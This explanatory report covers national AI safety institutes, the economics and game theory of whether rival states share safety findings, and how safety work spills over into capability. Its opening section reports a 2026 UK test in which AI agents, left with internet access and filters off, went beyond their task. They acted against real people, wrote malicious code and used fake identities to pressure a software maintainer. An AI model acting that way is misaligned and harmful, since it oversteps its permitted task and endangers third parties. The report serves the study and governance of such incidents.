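# National AI safety research and the sharing of its results between states, including rivals

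## National AI safety research and what it produces

AI safety research is technical work to find, measure and reduce the ways an AI system can cause serious harm. AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups do much of this research, and since 2023 governments have done it too. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others have set up national institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Each institute works for its own state, but the same models are used in many countries. A company in California can sell a model in Seoul and Lagos on the day of release, with the same flaws in both places. An institute that finds a flaw therefore has to decide whom to tell, at home and abroad.

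Britain's AI Security Institute faced that decision on 28 July 2026. That morning its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise in which staff set AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, running commands and reading the results) a hacking puzzle on a simulated computer network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most each model could do, they had left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst sequence, an agent wrote malicious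 code for a public software project, then created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. They notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted. They also raised the matter with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In early August they published an account of the incident, advising other testers to justify internet access case by case, watch each test as it runs, and assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. In Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security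 Centre, similarly warned that detection after the event will not be enough.

In its public account, the institute did not name any foreign government among those it had told. A foreign institute running the same kind of test would have learned of the danger from the website, about a week late, unless someone had warned it privately.

### Evaluations and model weights

The July exercise was an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The testers wanted to measure ability, specifically whether the models could solve a hacking challenge, but they got evidence about tendency, in this case what a model may do to strangers when it gets stuck.

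That evidence depends heavily on how the staff set up the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and misbehaved anyway. The AI Security Institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it declined to estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. A foreign government could learn very little from a figure such as "10 runs in 122" without the prompts, the settings and the list of disabled filters, so sharing a usable result usually means sharing much of the method too.

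Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Most leading American developers keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own machines and let customers send in requests. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models. An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, but to test a closed one it needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access.

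### What makes the research sovereign

Research is sovereign, as the term is used here, when the state chooses the agenda, holds the data and decides what to release. British officials did all three in July. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Britain's minister for AI wrote that government wants such control because it has to understand the risks of AI systems for itself and cannot leave the assessment to the companies that build them (Narayan, 2026).

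This control has a limit, and Britain reached it within two months. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British institute had typically tested such models before release, but this time the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from British testers until American authorities had examined them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026, citing Politico). A senior US official defended the request by saying that these were American companies. The administration also wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

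The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that Washington had dropped the request. The same day, Narayan told Parliament that Britain still had early access and was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain kept full control of its agenda, data and publications throughout, but this did not help it test a model that an American company would not hand over.

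### The national bodies

The bodies differ most in money and legal power. The table covers the five for which comparable details exist. The American budget and the comparison with Britain's come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The European, Japanese and Singaporean figures come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, and show what each body had at its start.

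| Body | Parent | Money | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Roughly $80 million a year (2026) | Voluntary access, often before release |
| US centre, CAISSI | Commerce Department | $10 million a year (2026) | Voluntary access |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Can demand information and impose sanctions |
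| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear in 2024 | Research and advice |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million to set up (2022) | Research and advice |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest research operation of the five, with more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models for dangers to national security and public safety and also works on remedies. Its listed tasks include sharing findings "with allies", a narrower group than the public. Its weakness is that it relies on developers' goodwill rather than legal powers. That may change under a clause the government proposed for a cybersecurity bill in October 2026, which would let it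 inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the latest name of the US AI Safety Institute. Its budget is $10 million a year, the same amount CFG recorded for the 2024/25 financial year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based in the United States.

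The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. One director lasted a few days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would stand in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on The Information.

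Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring it influence and perhaps money, and both could be right. CAISSI shows that a state's own research is not necessarily independent, because a state that decides what to release can do so on political grounds.

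The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but, at least at the start, had little research capacity. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which gives it a legal right to information that the British and American bodies have to request. CFG argued in 2024 that the office was not really a safety institute, because the European Commission had added that role to a regulator after the fact. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit, whereas Britain's team had recruited prominent researchers and published its first progress report after 81 days. This evidence comes from the office's first months, and its legal powers will last longer than its early hiring delays.

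Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, focuses on how to design and run evaluations and on possible standards. Singapore assigned the work to an existing research centre and had tested a leading model while larger countries were still recruiting. Canada committed 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.

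In February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association instead of a single new institute. The association links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This makes it harder for a foreign government to know whom to warn than if there were one laboratory with one director.

### Six kinds of result

What these bodies produce falls into six kinds, and the kinds differ in what a recipient can do with them.

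General findings concern AI systems as a class, and readers can use them without access to any particular model. In late November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day under the institute's name (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, also produced general findings.

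A test method specifies which task to set, under what conditions, and how to score the outcome. The three lessons from July and the design of the simulated network belong in this category. A foreign institute that receives a method can run the test itself, without having to trust anyone else's results.

Software tools put a method into working code. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation maintains its own testing software. A tool saves the recipient months of engineering, but the recipient has to place some trust in whoever wrote it.

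Governments and companies watch results on named models more closely than any other output. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use such results to estimate how soon a capability will be widely available. Because the results also rank a rival's products, an institute may publish or withhold them for reasons of national interest.

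Incident reports record what went wrong, who was affected and how the operators responded. They lose value quickly, because another operator may be about to make the same mistake.

The last kind, access to models or weights, is a means of producing results rather than a result itself. Black-box access lets testers only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internals. Testers may also receive a model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats these differences in access as pivotal to how well an evaluation can work. An institute usually cannot pass its access on. The British testers could switch off the filters on Mythos 5 because Anthropic trusted them with that setting, and a third country would have to earn Anthropic's trust itself.

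One event can produce several kinds of results. The July investigation produced an incident report, a finding about two named models, advice on test methods, and a general finding that near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules. An institute can therefore share these separately. It might send the advice on methods to every foreign tester within a day but give the full transcripts only to the developers.

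### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Governments and scholars use these words loosely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the academic literature has not settled on definitions, and offers a set clear enough to work with.

Coordination means that parties pursue an agreed goal separately and in parallel. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, for example, ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intention to guide AI towards good uses but did not commit to any joint work. Collaboration means that parties work jointly, as the American and British institutes did when they ran a safety test together. Cooperation covers both. An example is the wider partnership between the two countries, which provided for joint tests, common sets of evaluations, and exchanges of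 staff and of information about risks.

Rival states can coordinate by agreeing on a text, without showing each other anything else. To collaborate, each has to let the other's specialists see how it works and perhaps use its systems directly. A government that would happily sign a declaration with a rival may refuse to allow that.

### Separate programmes or a common one

Although a flaw in a model concerns everyone, one reason for a dozen states to each pay for their own testers is independence. A government with no specialists must rely on what a company or another government tells it, and the events of September 2026 showed that even a close ally may put its own review first. Another reason is that some work has to stay within the state. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that only authorised government bodies may handle the sensitive information that certain national security tests require.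 For example, testing whether a model helps to build a weapon requires people who know how to build one and are allowed to have that knowledge.

Replication is valuable because a second team that builds its own version of a test will often expose errors the first team cannot see, provided it works independently and doesn't copy the code. The institute found the faulty prompts of July because an emergency led it to recheck all 122 runs. Most evaluations never receive such scrutiny.

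The remaining reasons for national research are legal and linguistic. The EU needs evidence that fits the terms of the AI Act, which a test designed in the United States may not provide. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Korean or Malay, and testers who speak the language and know the local forms of fraud or incitement are more likely to notice these failures.

But separate institutes also duplicate each other's work. Each one that starts from nothing has to build simulated networks, write scoring software and negotiate with the same few developers. The developers get requests from many governments and choose which to work with. Some told CFG that they had worked with the British institute because it did the best work. If that is typical, weaker institutes will get less access, learn less and fall further behind.

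The shortage of experts is the more serious objection. Few people can run a demanding evaluation, and public bodies compete for them with companies that pay far more. Britain opened an office in San Francisco to be near such people. Few countries can do that, and a team of five generalists can't effectively scrutinise a developer or another state's findings. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries might divide the work by region or subject. For example, one institute could specialise in biological risks and others could rely on its results.

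Dividing the work between countries would make good sense for the infrastructure. Repeating a test is worth the money when a government is going to act on the result, but no one benefits from a dozen versions of the software that runs it. Dividing up the research itself is riskier. A country that gave up its own specialists in a subject would lose access to new findings if its partner stopped doing the work or stopped sharing it. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports.

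## Why a state might withhold a finding that would help everyone

Whatever the reason for CAISSI's silence, a government may withhold a safety finding even if all its officials want fewer AI accidents. Other countries get much of the benefit when a finding is released, while the country that releases it bears the drawbacks. Economists have long studied this pattern in goods such as clean air, and their terms help identify where the sharing of safety research fails.

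### A safety finding as a public good

A public good has two properties: one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and nobody can be kept from benefiting. A safety finding has the first property. When testers in Seoul adopt Britain's advice to watch each test as it runs, the advice remains just as useful to testers in Tokyo. Whether a finding has the second property depends on the state that holds it, which can keep the finding on a few computers but can't take it back or limit it to friendly states after publishing it.

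The lower risk from using a finding is a pure public good. If a Chinese developer uses an American method to stop its agents from attacking strangers' computers, people in Brazil are safer even though Brazil paid nothing, and the United States could not exclude them from that benefit.

The supply of safety research can fail at three points. Someone has to pay for the research, and each government would rather another did. The government that paid then has to release the result, which costs little money but may help a rival. A developer then has to use it, which takes engineering time and may make the product slower or less capable. Britain pays for its testing software and gives it away, which deals with the first two points, but it cannot make a foreign developer run the software.

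Discovery and use also differ in whose effort counts. Discovery is what economists call a best-shot good, because the best single effort decides how much everyone gets. Once one laboratory shows how to detect a model that hides its abilities, a weaker demonstration elsewhere adds little. Use is closer to a weakest-link good, like a sea wall that protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If one developer's system can do harm everywhere, careful work by the others does not make up for it. A rich state could make most of the discoveries alone and still be exposed to the least careful developer abroad, which gives it a selfish reason to share.

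### The sharing decision

Suppose that state A has a safety finding and could give it to a rival, state B. A gains if B's system becomes safer, because an accident in B could harm A. Against this, Bucknall and colleagues list several dangers. The work may advance what AI systems can do in general, or help the rival more than the giver. It may expose secrets, and a hostile partner may use joint work to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. For a simple gift of a finding, the main costs are capability spillover (a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research) and exposed secrets. On these terms, A should share if

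*q* × *d* × *L* > *r* × *G* + *K*

On the left, *L* is A's loss if B's system causes a disaster, *d* is the fall in the chance of that disaster if B uses the finding, and *q* is the chance that B uses it. On the right, *G* is the gain in B's capability, *r* is how much A minds each unit of that gain, and *K* is the expected harm from exposed secrets.

The weight *r* corresponds to the "rivalry coefficient" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. That formula has no term for disaster, which helps explain why the paper finds that competition drives every state to neglect safety. When the sum includes *L*, the answer depends on the values of its terms.

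In this invented example, a disaster in B would do A 1,000 points of harm. The finding would cut the probability of disaster from 5% to 3% if B used it, and there is an even chance that B will, so A's expected gain from sharing is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10 points. Sharing would also expose secrets, which A counts as a loss of 3 points. A counts each unit of B's capability as a loss of half a point, or a tenth of a point if B is an ally.

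| | Rival, spillover of 12 units | Rival, spillover of 16 units | Ally, spillover of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from B's safer system | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of spillover | 6 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Cost of exposed secrets | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Net result for A | +1 | −1 | +5.4 |

The choice reverses at a spillover of 14 units. Nobody can estimate spillover that precisely, so two officials who agree on every other number could give opposite advice in good faith. The last column shows why a government might share a finding with allies but not with a rival, even though an accident in the rival state would do the same harm.

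A's refusal can make sense for A but deprive everyone else of a much larger benefit. If each of ten neutral states would also lose 1,000 points in the same disaster, together they lose 100 points of expected benefit because A wants to avoid a loss of 1. They could pay A to release the finding, but only if they knew it existed.

The left side of the sum can shrink just as easily. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A government that puts the loss at 500 points instead of 1,000 gains only 5 from sharing, so it withholds the finding in both of the rival columns. A rival that suspects a trick and doesn't use the finding also reduces the gain, by lowering *q*.

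### Repetition and reciprocity

States that would not share findings in a single exchange may do so if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. In the case where A loses 1 point by sharing, suppose that A and B each make a finding every year, and that B's is worth 4 points to A. If both share, A gains 3 points a year. If A withholds its finding, it gains 4 points that year and nothing afterwards, because B stops sharing too. A therefore does better to keep sharing if it values a point next year at more than a quarter of a point this year.

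B cannot see a finding that A has hidden. If B takes five years to notice, reciprocity will keep A sharing only if A values each year at about 76% or more of the year before. The chance that the arrangement will end anyway, through a war or a change of government, raises that threshold further. Reciprocity should work best for results whose existence a partner can infer, such as those of a test both sides scheduled in advance.

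*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. States under the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear help. Paying the laggard money instead would not work. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and the threat that it will do so gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

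The bargain can work even if monitoring is imperfect. When the prize for winning is large, however, it may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. It is also demanding for the leader, which has to hand over knowledge of capabilities and let its rival stay close behind. Stafford and Trager did not model investment in safety, and a laggard might not give up the race in exchange for safety findings alone.

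### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The analysis of sharing above treats B's risk as a fixed number that a finding lowers by a fixed amount. In practice, B chooses how careful to be, depending on what it believes about A. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of that choice, which many later papers extend.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity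 of 1, a team sees a rival's success as equally bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is short when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But its AI is riskier by ε in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1, so more enmity or more teams means less safety.

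If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends only on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, so a leader that sees a rival just behind drops nearly all its precautions.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

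| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The model's best-known result is that ignorance is safest in both rows. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on the row. When the rivals are bitter and the race depends mainly on skill, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk. In the lower row it reduces the risk, because a weak team gambles more when it doesn't know its rival's capability. A state can't choose complete ignorance, since it knows something about its own programme, so only the private and public columns matter for policy.

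All the information in Armstrong and colleagues' model concerns capabilities. The model doesn't include safety techniques that one team could pass to another, so it is no reason to withhold them. The closest match among national institutes' outputs is a result on a named AI model, such as Britain's estimate of how far two Chinese open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking ability. A leader that learns how short its lead is may take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues favoured sharing technologies and merging projects, because both could reduce enmity, and they warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

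### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought this unrealistic because research involves luck. Their 2023 paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keeps most of the set-up but limits it to two states and adds a number *m* for decisiveness, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If one state's score is 0.5 higher than the other's, it wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% when *m* is 10.

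This change reverses the warning about information in many cases. In one example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above 6, and safer below that. If luck plays a large part, a state gains little by skimping on safety, and two states that know they are evenly matched have less reason to do so. Public knowledge also shows some states that they are hopelessly behind, so they compete less, whereas a weak state that does not know how far behind it is may gamble.

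Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Credible disclosure of the true Soviet figure might have prevented some of this buildup. But disclosure can also start a race, as it did in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead in space.

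These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to show how the mechanism works. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. In their account of the atomic bomb, for example, estimates made in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could see a clear path to a weapon, and the work had become secret and hurried. In the model, rising decisiveness explains the change. But the United States had also entered the war by then, and enmity alone could explain the change.

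If decisiveness does rise as a technology matures, states should find it easiest to disclose their capabilities early, while nobody knows which approach will work. Leading AI companies now improve their models along fairly well-understood lines, which suggests a more decisive race than in 2013. But a state can disclose its capabilities only as accurately as it can measure them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. A rival may therefore remain unsure of a state's capabilities even if that state publishes everything it knows.

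The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The British tests of July 2026 cast doubt on this, because agents from two different companies acted against real targets in a single exercise. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, both states became less careful. If both states' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, each state that does not know its own capability chooses a safety level only 55% as high as when the winner's alone counts, unless it was already at the maximum. This is the public-good problem again, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a parallel from climate policy, where states cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides because each kept more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

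### When safer technology raises the risk

Cheaper or better safety measures can also lead people to take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because of wearing a seatbelt. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also a draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked whether this effect could be strong enough that a safety improvement makes a disaster more likely overall.

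Their model runs over many periods. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1 point, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

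In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3), one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. If each attempt with the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use the weaker version only if the state that is behind catches up. Below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. Working the example through, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time when the risk per attempt is 21%, but about 17% of the time when it is 16%. Safer technology makes disaster more likely here because the higher risk per attempt had deterred both states from deploying it. Once both are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the risk.

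Sharing a safety finding is more likely to help when the recipient is a bitter rival, because such a rival is more likely to be deploying its most dangerous systems already and so has less restraint to abandon. Risk compensation is a bigger worry with a moderately hostile rival that is still holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a technique until it is good enough to cut the risk substantially, and that they could work on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology so that states have a reason to choose it.

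Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* suggests that this argument should carry little weight with governments. It describes a closely related model, also developed by Trager, Stafford and Dafoe with others, in which risk compensation usually cancels part of the benefit of a safety improvement and may cancel all of it. Total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest follows a particular formula. The post calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

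The draft's results stay much the same when no level of knowledge is completely safe, or when more than two states compete. Stafford and colleagues also assumed that states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so they did not get their result by choosing a dangerous one. But the sudden jump between 20% and 17% depends on states knowing and agreeing on the risk of each attempt. Real governments have no such figure for an AI system, and a modest safety finding would probably change their behaviour gradually. Risk compensation is therefore a good reason to lower *d*, the expected fall in B's risk, when deciding whether to share, but a weak reason to assume that *d* is negative.

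*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably make a race safer, especially when those developers care only slightly more about safety than their competitors do.

Stafford and colleagues also compared close races with lopsided ones. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance, it takes desperate gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarised the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which is only half of the finding. The other half matters more to a leader deciding whether to share, because a spillover that helps a desperate rival catch up could make the leader safer.

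There is some evidence that people behave like the desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants ran rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. The paper reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. But such games leave out the shared danger. In a version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1, and only that company bears the risk. A government that endangers its own population along with its rival's may or may not be more careful.

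### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Real competitors watch each other for years, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, showed that this can greatly change the outcome. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

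Purely selfish firms sometimes hold back in this model, and faster safety research makes them more likely to. Suppose each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and the danger beyond the safety line is a constant 0.3 per unit of time. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms cannot sustain moving along the safety line together, and they race. If it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, moving along the line is stable and all-out racing is not, because the firms lose so little by waiting for safety research that gambling to get ahead isn't worth it.

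This result is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology could encourage recklessness, because the two concern different kinds of safety improvement. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a lower danger beyond the safety line favours racing. With safety research at half speed, cutting the danger from 1.2 to 0.4 takes the firms from pacing to racing. So a finding that lets a careful developer go faster encourages restraint, while one that only makes a reckless developer less likely to cause a disaster can weaken it. Many findings will do some of both, but a state worried about risk compensation has good reason to share the first kind.

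Learning that a rival is close encourages a competitor to cut corners in a one-off race, but in a continuing race, seeing the rival's progress lets each side check that the other is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for a time. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if that time is short enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found that a firm is more willing to stop if it knows its rival will see it stop, although each would still prefer to stop second.

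At some levels of danger firms only race, and at others they only hold back. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what firms expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether states are in this position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. If the trust dilemma is the better description, sharing a safety finding could have a benefit beyond its technical content, because it would give a rival evidence that the sender is not trying to win regardless of the consequences. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one.

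These models all leave out a national institute's decision about whether to share a finding. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms draw on the same safety research, which advances at a fixed speed, as if every finding reached everyone at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate at which players learn about safety, and lists this among its limitations. A state that withholds a finding slows its rival's learning but not its own. It may stay behind its own line while the rival, without the finding, crosses into danger sooner, and the resulting disaster would harm both.

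## Separating safety knowledge from capability knowledge

A state deciding whether to share a finding with a rival needs some idea of how much more capable the finding would make the rival's systems. The history of one of the field's best-known techniques suggests that few findings improve only safety. A government could release those few freely, but it would still have to debate whether to share the rest.

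### How a safety method made better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, and it often made things up or ignored what the user wanted. The researchers' 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 prompts, using the second model's predictions to score its answers.

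On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, the resulting models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they showed no significant improvement on bias. The contractors preferred the largest new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a new model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

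A developer that adopted RLHF to make its model safer also got a more useful product, possibly from a much smaller model, which is why Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of capability spillover. The gain was more in usefulness than in raw ability. On some standard language tests, the models trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and largely removed it by adjusting the training.

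People still dispute how much RLHF sped up AI development. Critics point to ChatGPT, which used it and set off a wave of investment. Defenders reply that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have developed RLHF anyway. That last point matters for sharing because a state should count as spillover only what its rival would not soon have found by itself.

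### Attempts to draw the line

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. This distinction describes the aim of safety research well but is less helpful for deciding what to share. To show that a model resists attack, researchers have to attack it, and the paper argues that the 0.1% of cases where a system failed are more informative than the 99.9% where it passed. Those failures are the results that a foreign developer most needs to see and that an attacker would most like to have.

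Another approach is the checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), on which researchers answer whether their work advances general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency. A yes counts as some evidence against the work, but not decisive evidence. The goals also include helpfulness and following clear instructions, so RLHF would get a yes for both.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) thought such questions needed measurement. They reduced the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of ability to one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer.

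| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

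About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. Arguments made in advance were a poor way to predict which ones would. For example, among tests of resistance to hostile inputs, scores on an older collection of tricky sentences had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while scores on the jailbreak tests were negatively correlated with it.

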